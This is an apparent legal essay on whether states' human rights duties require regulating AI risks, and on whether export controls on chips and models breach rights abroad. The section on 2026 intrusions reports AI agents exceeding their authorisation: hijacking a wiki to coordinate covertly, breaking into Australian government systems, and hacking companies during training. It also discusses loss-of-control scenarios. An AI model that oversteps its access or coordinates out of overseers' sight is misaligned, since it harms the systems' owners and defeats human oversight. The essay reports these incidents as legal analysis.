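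Druzin and colleagues then connect precaution to the right to life, which human rights courts and committees can already apply. The ban on arbitrary killing binds only the state's own agents, but states also have a positive duty to protect people from others. Druzin and colleagues argue that this duty extends to threats that don't come from humans. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect a town from mudslides. If states must protect people from mudslides, they presumably must also protect them from an AI system that nobody controls. For threats that cross borders, the paper relies on the Inter-American Court's environmental opinion and the Human Rights Committee's general comment 36.

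European judgments on dangerous activities set out what the duty requires. A state must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity and keep assessing its risks. It must also investigate deaths and hold those at fault to account. Druzin and colleagues think that a developer who builds a system knowing that nobody can predict what it will do should bear more responsibility, not less.

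### A case against the United States

According to a 2023 version of the argument, the United States violated the right to life under article 6 of the ICCPR by failing to regulate companies such as OpenAI. The main evidence is a White House research plan, updated that year, which mentioned "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On this view, the government knew of the danger, knew that companies were trying to build such systems, and had the power to license and supervise them.

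The argument is supposed to succeed even under the stricter test in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. After months of disturbing incidents that the police knew about, the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The European Court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person from someone's criminal acts and did not take reasonable measures. The Osmans lost this part of their case because the police had no clear evidence that the teacher was about to kill.

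Later judgments make the test easier to apply to AI. The Court has accepted that the duty can protect the public at large, not just identified people. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), where a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people living nearby, it also found that a risk was immediate even though it had existed for years. Supporters of the case against the United States say ChatGPT made the danger of advanced AI "real" in the same sense, because it showed officials and ordinary people how quickly the technology was advancing.

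That comparison is weak. Two years before the Istanbul explosion, experts told the authorities that the tip had no system to prevent one, and nobody doubted that methane explodes. ChatGPT showed that AI was improving rapidly, but not that a later system would escape human control. One sentence in a research plan shows only that officials had heard of the risk, not that they thought it likely.

The accusation avoids the dispute over jurisdiction, because an AI system that killed everyone would kill Americans too. Even on its own strict reading of the ICCPR, the United States must protect the lives of people on its territory, and regulation that protected them from extinction would also protect everyone else. Individuals cannot take this complaint to the Human Rights Committee, but another state could, because the United States has accepted article 41's procedure for complaints between states.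 The Committee could only try to arrange a settlement and write a report.

### Is precaution binding?

Druzin and colleagues cite much of the evidence against their own claim about precaution. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body was cautious about precaution's status outside environmental law, and in 2006 a WTO panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, one of the scholars they rely on, thinks that in general international law precaution applies only to the environment. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules. This makes it difficult to derive a new duty to regulate AI from precaution alone.

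The argument can succeed with a weaker precautionary principle, under which a state could not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Due diligence already obliges a state to investigate plausible dangers, and the right to life already covers threats that have not yet killed anyone.

The principle is more useful to a cautious government defending its own regulation. If B restricted a model from A and A complained to the WTO, B could cite the Appellate Body's 2001 ruling on asbestos, which lets a government rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. Current law gives B better grounds for keeping a risky model out than for making A stop building it.

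### From a non-zero risk to a foreseeable one

Druzin and colleagues start from the claim that the risk of extinction is generally agreed to be above zero. This standard is too low, because almost any disaster someone can describe has a risk above zero. General comment 36 requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a threat can be possible without being reasonably foreseeable.

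One way to decide whether an unlikely disaster creates a duty is to multiply its probability by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which would justify considerable expense. But nobody has a reliable probability for an AI disaster. The calculation could also support opposite policies. A state that fears another will build a dangerous system first could use it to justify going faster.

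The case law gives less support than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Indigenous people living on low islands in the Torres Strait complained that rising seas threatened their lives. The Human Rights Committee found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because the danger was 10 to 15 years away, which gave Australia time to protect or relocate them. A could reply that it also has time to make its AI safe. This is convincing only if A is using that time, and repealing the rule on safety reports suggests that it is not.

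The European cases also involved familiar dangers, such as methane at a rubbish tip, cyanide from a gold mine and water behind a dam. The authorities may not have known when an accident would happen, but they knew how it could happen. Experts still disagree about how loss of control over AI could happen. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it does not explain how such a catastrophe would happen.

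The best solution is for courts to require stronger evidence for more demanding measures. A plausible risk of mass death should be enough for a court to make A collect safety reports and employ people who can understand them. A court should require much stronger evidence before ordering A to stop developing a whole class of systems.

### The cost of caution

Critics of regulation say that precaution ignores the benefits people would lose. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and large, whereas there is no consensus that it threatens human survival. He would postpone any regulation of that threat until governments know more. He draws on Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), which criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle as paralysing because both action and inaction carry risks. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, in a 2019 paper for a US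 technology think tank, warn that precautionary policies respond to exaggerated fears and hold back growth and social progress.

Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein's work gives these critics little support, because he makes an exception for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For those risks, he recommends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" with a large margin of safety. He asks regulators to choose the cheapest effective measures, without requiring them to prove that benefits exceed costs. The Rio Declaration also refers to "cost-effective" measures, a standard that Druzin and colleagues distinguish from a full cost-benefit analysis.

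This is a good answer to McGinnis's proposal to wait, because a government cannot correct its mistake after an irreversible disaster, but it is a poor defence of one of their own proposals, that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the harm they could cause. Hardly any advanced model would pass that test, and the people of B would lose medical tools that might save lives. Requiring developers to test their agents in isolation and report intrusions would be far less burdensome, so the critics' objection has little force against it.

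### The intrusions of 2026

Governments have acknowledged the more serious dangers for years. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". At a summit that November, China's representative called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for dominance, also warns that the most powerful systems may help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons.

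The UN General Assembly also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the science, with 40 members who serve as individual experts. The panel's 2026 preliminary report matters legally as notice, because a UN member can no longer easily claim that it had not heard of the dangers the report describes. Where the evidence is divided, though, a scientific report gives governments notice only that the danger is disputed. The report also cannot establish that any state has broken the law, because the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

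There is now direct evidence of intrusions by AI agents. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and appear to have used it to coordinate with each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, which went undetected until late August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes that OpenAI had given the agents ordinary web search tasks, which did not call for attacking anything. He also thinks the company knew about the wiki well before the public did, because computers with OpenAI addresses visited the site just before the activity stopped. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards.

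In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a government website for healthcare statistics on 18 June and reached non-public data, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". The damage seems to have been limited. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not access anyone's medical records and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, knew of no "broader compromises" to the country's network.

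In late September, it was still in dispute whether the agent had also written files to an internal server. Albanese said it had. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the investigation was continuing. If Albanese is right, the agent altered a government system as well as reading from it, which would strengthen a complaint that it had interfered with Australia's sovereignty.

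EJIL: Talk! also lists a July attack in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, which provides tools for AI developers, and four incidents involving Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic first acknowledged that Claude had hacked three companies during training, and on 9 September it reported the fourth incident, which involved an early version of the model.

The companies have responded partly with promises. OpenAI apologised to Australia and offered money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). After the wiki incident, it had promised a framework for disclosing such events. These measures might help the next victim, but a voluntary framework lets the company decide what a government learns.

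### What the United States could have known

After these incidents, no government that hosts a leading developer can plausibly call an agent's intrusion into a foreign system unforeseeable. It is harder to show that US officials should have foreseen the Australian intrusion in June, since most of the reports came later. Gibson (2026) writes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address.

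A government that relies on companies to volunteer this information may learn of a danger months late. Australia could argue that the United States should have required prompt reports, which is a stronger argument than that it should have guessed what had happened inside OpenAI. But few governments had suitable rules. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but Constantin points out that the deadlines did not cover this kind of event (*OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). If most careful governments had no such rule in June, its absence is weak evidence of negligence, though the same gap would be much harder to defend a year later.

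The harm in Germany and Australia was also too slight to make either case a good test of the right to life. Governments already know that an intrusion into a hospital could do far more harm. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry spread to Britain's National Health Service and led hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments and operations. A could therefore foresee that an agent might enter an outside network and that losing a network can endanger patients, even if the exact sequence in B had never happened before.

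### Many developers, many states

Even a foreseeable harm may have too many causes for victims to hold one state responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Victims also have trouble proving what went wrong inside a system whose makers cannot fully explain its decisions.

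When several states fail to prevent the same harm, international law holds each responsible for its own conduct. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot excuse its failure to act by showing that its efforts alone would have been insufficient, because several states acting together might have succeeded. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Urgenda* (2019), when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions even though they were a tiny share of the world's total. So State A could not defend its weak supervision of AI developers by pointing out that State C also supervises its developers badly.

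These rulings help to prove a breach but are much less useful for showing who must compensate the victims. They also do not fit every kind of contribution. Emissions from different countries mix in the atmosphere and cause harm together, whereas one company's model might cause an AI disaster alone. Suppose C's developer skips its safety tests to keep up with A, and its model then causes deaths in B. A's policy put pressure on C, but C's developer made the decision, and A had no power over the model. A human rights committee would probably not regard A's effect on the victims as "direct".

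Tran would make it easier for victims to recover compensation without finding out exactly who was at fault. She examines pooled funds, strict liability (which does not require proof of carelessness), and "channelling" claims to one party, as agreements on nuclear accidents already do with the operator of the plant. She sees little immediate prospect of a binding global scheme for AI because states are racing each other. A compensation scheme would also not by itself establish that any state had violated human rights.

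### Three risks compared

The evidence is much better for some risks than for others.

| Risk | What A knows | Link to victims abroad | What A can do | How well it meets the legal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an agent | Companies have reported specific cases | Short, since nobody else has to choose to do harm | Isolate tests, limit access and require reports | Well, if the harm is serious |
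| Large-scale misuse | Governments have warned of it and attackers already use AI | Longer, because an attacker chooses to use the model | Monitor and block users, but not after the developer releases the model for download | Moderately |
| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen | Potentially short, but perhaps with many contributors | Fund research, test for warning signs and cooperate with other states | Poorly for proving a breach, but well enough to require investigation |

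Intrusion comes first because officials can identify both the danger and the remedy. Before 2026, A might have called the risk of AI agents breaking into foreign systems theoretical. Such break-ins are now a known type of accident, and A can take precautions against them without giving up its lead.

Large-scale misuse may be just as predictable. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world, succeeding in a few cases. An attacker's free choice does not always end the state's duty, since *Osman* concerned protection from a murderer. But the Osmans lived in Britain, which clearly had jurisdiction over them. For victims abroad, the Human Rights Committee requires a direct effect, and the attacker's decision makes the effect less direct.

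How a developer distributes its model also matters. If attackers use a model on the developer's servers in A, the developer can detect them and cut them off, and A can require it to try. If they have downloaded the model, neither A nor the developer can stop them. A safety assessment before release would then be A's most important chance to protect people abroad. A would not be at fault merely for allowing open models.

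Loss of control would be the gravest of these harms, but the evidence for it is the most disputed. In the 2026 incidents, agents with harmless tasks used outside websites in ways their developer had not authorised. This gives governments a good reason to investigate whether people could stop a more capable system, though it does not prove that they couldn't. A state that refused to investigate such warnings would be in a weak position if one of its systems later caused mass deaths.

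### Racing and careless racing

A state does not breach a duty to prevent harm merely by trying to build the most capable AI first. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that international law does not limit a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted a limit. It would be surprising if a general rule restricted civilian technology more tightly than weapons. Due diligence also concerns the care a state takes, and a state could develop AI faster than any other while taking the most care.

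Evidence of a race can still help prove carelessness. If A set release dates that left no time for safety tests, or repealed the reporting rule only to gain a few months on C, the pressure to win would explain why A neglected its duty. The breach would be the failure to take precautions, so B would not have to show that A's ambition was unlawful, and A could correct the breach without giving up that ambition.

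If no precaution could make a particular kind of system acceptably safe, developing it at any speed would be careless. Druzin and colleagues argue that if developers cannot design AI to respect the right to life, states must reconsider whether their AI programmes are compatible with that right. But someone would first have to establish that the system posed a real risk of mass death and that the available safeguards were inadequate, and governments have not agreed on either point.

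Deciding whether the harm is foreseeable enough would take both a scientific finding and a legal ruling. The UN's AI panel is the obvious source for the finding, but its conclusions may carry less weight than the climate science that the International Court of Justice relied on in 2025. Governments would find it hard to dispute the main summaries of the UN's climate panel in court because they approve them line by line, whereas the AI panel's members speak only for themselves.

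The Human Rights Committee could apply general comment 36 to AI when it next reviews the United States, but the US government would probably reject its conclusions. An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would be more authoritative, and the UN General Assembly could request one without the consent of either leading AI power. The Assembly would need to ask whether the customary duty to prevent significant harm covers AI, and whether a state may allow the development of a system when nobody can show that its safeguards work.

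## Does withholding chips and models breach the rights of people abroad?

Better supervision of AI agents would protect State B's hospitals from attack, but it would not help them buy a medical model that State A forbids selling to them. To challenge the ban, patients in B would have to show that withholding AI from people abroad can violate those people's rights. Governments that control exports generally consider what to withhold their own decision.

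### Science, health and development

The most relevant right is in ICESCR article 15(1)(b), which recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The main guide to its meaning is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). The Committee counts medical and information technology among the applications of science and discusses AI by name. It also interprets the article as including a right to take part in science, so researchers in B who need computing power, as well as patients, could invoke it.

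The comment lists core obligations, which states must treat as a priority. One is to ensure access to applications of science that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health". Another is to promote international scientific contacts without restricting the movement of "persons, goods and knowledge" more than ICESCR article 4 allows. This second obligation bears most directly on a ban on exporting chips or models. The Committee interprets article 4 as requiring a state to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and to ensure that the burden on the right does not outweigh the benefit.

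The comment's passages on duties abroad are much narrower. They require states to consider the right to science when they negotiate intellectual property agreements and vote in international organisations, and to regulate multinational companies they control. They do not mention export controls. The Committee writes only that developed states "should" support science in developing countries and that the benefits of science "should be shared, with due incentives and regulations". The comment is not binding, and Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann link its influence to its legitimacy in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, so a government could easily dismiss a duty to export that the Committee never stated.

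The right to health in ICESCR article 12 makes the patients' case more concrete. According to general comment 25, states must make available the best scientific applications that people need to reach the highest attainable standard of health. But each state must do this with the resources it has, including international assistance, so the duty falls first on B.

The right to development has a weaker basis in treaties. The UN General Assembly's 1986 declaration calls it an inalienable human right and gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. The United States cast the only vote against it. The African Charter makes the right binding on African states, but none of them controls the supply of advanced chips. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent the General Assembly a draft treaty on the right, which would bind only states that ratify it. A complaint that export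 controls hold back B's whole economy therefore has wide political support but little basis in treaty law.

### Obstructing and sharing

The people of country B could ask country A to share its technology, or they could ask A not to stop others from supplying it. The second request has more legal support. Many companies want to sell B their chips and models, and a ban by A would block those sales. General comment 25 treats obstacles to international collaboration among scientists as a breach of the duty to respect the right to science, unless article 4 justifies them. A ban can therefore breach this duty, rather than merely fail to help, even if B has never had the technology.

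The case is different if the company itself decides not to sell. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) describes such a decision by the largest maker of AI chips. To challenge it, the people affected would have to argue that the US government must make Nvidia sell, which is a demand to share. They would have a better argument if the government's rules had made the sales too risky for the company.

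### Controls on chips and their ingredients

The current US controls on chips date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules. In January 2025 its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the first control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, for certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, and stopped enforcing it.

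In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that, under older restrictions, they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

The newest rule dates from 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it restricts sales to overseas data centres to stop companies from embargoed countries using American chips there to train advanced models. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China, Iran and Sudan. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are not under embargo. The bureau cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (*US moves to block China’s remote access to AI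 chips*, 2026). More than 600 million people live in those five countries, and a university in Brazil may now have to wait for chips because of the risk that a company in China might use them.

However, a licence requirement still allows exports that the bureau approves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped", so the records do not show how many chips anyone received.

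China restricts exports of materials that chipmakers need. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced that some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths would also need a licence, and that it would review applications case by case if the goods were for advanced chips or for AI with military potential. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, and exempted exports for emergency medical care and disaster relief. In November 2025, after talks with the United States, China suspended both the ban and the October rules for about a year.

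A complaint against China's export controls on metals could rely on the ICESCR, but a patient would have to show that the controls caused a metal shortage, that the shortage prevented a chip from being made, and that the chip would have run a model that could have read the patient's scan.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its other models remained available.

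The letter gave a reason but little detail. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not check its side.

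On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so people abroad can lose access through an informal request too.

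Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools without warning. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals had been "piloting" the model. A hospital running a pilot can usually return to its previous methods, so these reports are evidence of lost access but not of harm to patients. The loss may have been more serious for security teams, since Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

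Although the ICESCR does not bind the United States, the order is a good test of what its article 4 would require. A limitation must have a basis in law, and the order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the bureau control such access. Harvard Law Review adds that users see only a model's answers, never its weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation, but existing rules do not treat the mere possibility of access as an export. An American customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

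There is also no sign that officials considered patients abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A government facing an emergency may have to act before it can study the consequences, but it could still study them in the following days and exempt hospitals once it knew they were affected.

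### Principle 22 and coercive measures

Principle 22 of the Maastricht Principles forbids measures, including embargoes, that would nullify or impair economic, social and cultural rights, even if the state intends no harm. De Schutter and colleagues apply it to trade bans, and even to threats of them, but only where there is a "significant negative impact" on a group's ability to realise its rights. Lost income for producers or officials is not enough. A ban would probably not meet this threshold if it only delayed B's AI start-ups, but it might if it left a region with nobody to read its cancer scans.

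The last sentence of Principle 22 is stricter. It requires states to refrain "in all circumstances" from embargoes on goods and services essential to core obligations, so a security reason would not excuse one. This rule draws on the Committee's general comments on food, water and health. In the health comment, from 2000, the Committee said that states should never restrict another country's supply of medicines and medical equipment, or use that supply to apply political pressure. Regulators in many countries already treat software that reads scans as a medical device. But the core health duties in that comment concern things like essential medicines, basic food and safe water. A medical AI model would count as similarly essential only if patients had practically no other way to get a diagnosis.

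Developing countries make a broader complaint at the UN about what they call "unilateral coercive measures". The General Assembly regularly condemns such measures, and in 2014 the Human Rights Council created a special rapporteur to study their effects. The United States and EU members vote against these resolutions. A ban under customary international law would be hard to establish while the states that impose most sanctions reject it.

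The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means economic pressure by one state to make another change its policy. That is a rather poor description of a control meant to preserve a lead, because the state imposing it may only want to keep the chips from the other state. It better describes the White House's plan to threaten tariffs against allies that sell what American firms are not allowed to sell. Principle 22 is more useful to patients because it depends on a measure's effects, whatever its aim.

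The best judicial precedent is an October 2018 order by the International Court of Justice in a case Iran brought against the United States. The Court told the United States to remove obstacles that its renewed sanctions created for exports to Iran of medicines, medical devices, food, and parts and services for civil aircraft safety. American rules already exempted much of the humanitarian trade, but the judges found that importing these goods had become difficult in practice. The order was provisional and relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship, and the United States announced the same day that it would leave the treaty. The order shows why a court should check whether an exemption actually works, though it does not show that every state has a duty to remove such obstacles.

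### Why a state may refuse

A's lawyers would reply that no state has to export dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. States have created a duty to share by treaty in the nuclear field, where article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Even so, nuclear suppliers insist on safeguards and refuse some sales. AI has no comparable treaty, although developing countries are demanding access at the UN. This argument is a convincing answer to a demand that A share its best chips, but a weaker defence of a ban on medical goods, because the Court made an exception for other legal obligations, and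 the right to health may be one. GATT article XXI would not justify breaching that right, since it excuses only breaches of the GATT.

Export controls can also protect people abroad. A government might use advanced chips for mass surveillance, and criminals might use a model to attack the same hospitals that want access to it. If A must take care that its developers do not endanger people in B, that duty may include limiting who can use a dangerous model. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts limits on applications of science for safety reasons, and it urges states to make agreements against dangerous technologies such as AI-based autonomous weapons.

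This justifies a control only so far as the control reduces the danger. The November rule makes data centres and exporters check who owns and controls their customers, which is at least relevant to the risk of diversion. The June order applied equally to a surgeon in London and an intelligence officer in Moscow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. A ban that serves only to keep A's lead would need a different justification, because it protects people in B only if A's lead itself makes them safer.

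The best reply in most cases today is that a frontier model is seldom essential. A poor clinic usually needs nurses, electricity and medicines more urgently, and an older or smaller model may read its scans well enough. But what counts as essential changes over time. Combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, at prices few other countries could pay. By 2002 the World Health Organization had put the main drugs on its list of essential medicines. Medical AI might also become essential if doctors come to depend on it.

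### Two versions of State A's ban

Suppose A adopts a targeted control. It restricts chips and model weights that could help a rival's army, but lets hospitals in B use the medical model through the developer's servers. Officials must answer any request for a medical licence within two weeks. Alternatively, suppose A imposes a blanket ban that stops its companies from supplying any advanced chip or model to anyone in B.

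| | Targeted control with a medical exemption | Blanket ban |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospitals lose | Little, if the exemption works | Every service from A's companies |
| B's main complaint | A will not help it build its own AI industry | A is obstructing medical care |
| Right with most support | Development | Health and the benefits of science |
| ICESCR article 4 | A can probably justify the control if the military risk is real | Hard to satisfy, because a narrower control was available |
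| Principle 22 | Breach only if the exemption fails and patients suffer | Breach if the effect on patients is significant, and no excuse if the model is essential |

The targeted control is the best evidence against the blanket ban, because it shows that A could have kept chips from a rival's army without keeping the medical model from patients. A would need to explain why exempting the medical model was too dangerous. It might have evidence that soldiers could use the model for something else, or that people in B were reselling access. Without such evidence, the blanket ban would fail the requirement to choose the least restrictive measure.

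The exemption could still fail if the developer found it cheaper to leave B than to deal with licences. Patients would then be no better off than under the blanket ban. A should therefore check who is receiving the service, and change the rules if nobody is.

Banning a model already in use is especially hard to justify under General comment 25, which contains a strong presumption against measures that reduce people's existing enjoyment of the right to science. Unless the danger was immediate, A could give hospitals a few months to find a replacement and would lose little by waiting.

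If human rights duties require control over a person or territory, however, A could impose either version without owing the patients an explanation.

### Evidence of deprivation

B would need to show that patients went without care because of the ban, which neither the number of blocked chips nor a minister's complaint about lost access would prove. The most useful evidence would be hospital records from before and after the ban, showing how long patients waited for scan results and how advanced their cancers were when doctors found them. Comparing these with records from similar hospitals in a country that kept the model would help rule out other causes, such as a strike or a cut in B's health budget.

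B would also have to show that it had no adequate substitute. A could point to open-weight models, suppliers in other countries, or radiologists abroad who could read scans over the internet. B would need evidence that it had tried these and that they were too slow, too expensive or too inaccurate. Records of licence applications would matter too, because if hospitals had applied and A had refused or not replied, A could hardly say that it did not know about the patients.

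If the evidence on these points were strong, the hospitals would have a serious complaint even if the model was not essential enough for the absolute ban in Principle 22 to apply. Without that evidence, B could argue only that A should share its technology, a claim the treaties barely support. The June order lasted less than three weeks, which is probably too short for hospital records to show whether it harmed anyone.

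## Is dominance unlawful before anyone is harmed?

Suppose State A drops its export ban and State B comes to depend on A's models, which work well. Nobody is injured or goes without care, but A could end the service at any time, and B's ministers think about that whenever they consider a policy A might dislike. International law has several rules against one state dominating another, but a state breaks almost all of them only when it uses its power.

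### What a state may build

The best answer to the claim that a decisive lead is unlawful in itself comes from the 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment (para. 269), in which the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", limit its armaments. The ruling protected the weaker country. The United States had tried to justify its activities against Nicaragua partly by arguing that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and showed aggressive intent, and the Court considered this argument irrelevant. A legal limit on how strong a state may become would have given the United States an excuse to act against a much smaller state, and could give State A an excuse to sabotage State C's data centres.

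Several years later, the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments argued that merely possessing them was an unlawful threat of force. The International Court of Justice (1996) accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention behind it is credible. But it said that whether possession is an unlawful threat depends on the use of force the state has in mind. Deterrence is unlawful if the attack would be aimed at another state's territory or political independence, or if it is planned as self-defence but would necessarily be disproportionate.

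The International Court of Justice thought nuclear weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", yet its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* records that it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. If a nuclear arsenal is not automatically a threat of force, a lead in AI cannot automatically be one either.

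Neither ruling gives A complete freedom. The 1996 opinion also held that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, a duty already in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though no such treaty exists for AI. Some governments told the Court that the *Nicaragua* passage concerned only the possession of armaments, not their threat or use. That reading seems right. Paragraph 269 allows A to have a lead, but it does not settle what A may do with it or how carefully A must build it.

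### Military preparation in peacetime

In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) finds few rules on what armed forces do before a war that would restrain work on military AI. He imagines a drone fleet whose designers trained it mostly on data from fighting in open countryside. Over a crowded city, the drones flag people repairing rooftop antennas as suspicious and send more alerts than their operators can check. Any unlawful killings would happen during the war, but the designers would have made them likely years earlier.

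International criminal law covers planning a war of aggression, but the threshold for prosecution is very high. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict. The laws of war come closest to regulating preparation, because article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. But the United States, India, Iran and Israel are not parties. Of the 174 states that are, only a handful have publicly acknowledged carrying out such reviews. It is also unclear whether the duty covers military software that is not itself a weapon.

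Lubin wants international law to develop a *jus ante bellum*, or law of just preparation for war, through new treaties or broader readings of existing duties. He leaves human rights law out of his survey, though under general comment 36 states should consider the right to life when they develop weapons. His proposal would regulate how A prepares for war, but A could follow all its rules and still have an overwhelming lead over C.

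### When pressure becomes intervention

The customary rule of non-intervention offers B more. B must show that A interfered in a matter B is entitled to decide for itself, and that A used coercion to do so. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that these matters include a state's foreign policy and its choice of political, economic, social and cultural system. The rule clearly covers A's demand that B drop its AI liability law, which concerns B's own legislation, and A's demand that B apply A's export controls to its neighbours, which concerns B's foreign policy.

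Coercion is harder to prove. The Court called it the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but never defined it, and its treatment of economic pressure helps A. The United States had ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar import quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful individually but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The judges rejected this in one sentence, with almost no explanation. But they found that the embargo breached the 1956 treaty of friendship, so a supply treaty would protect B much better than customary law alone.

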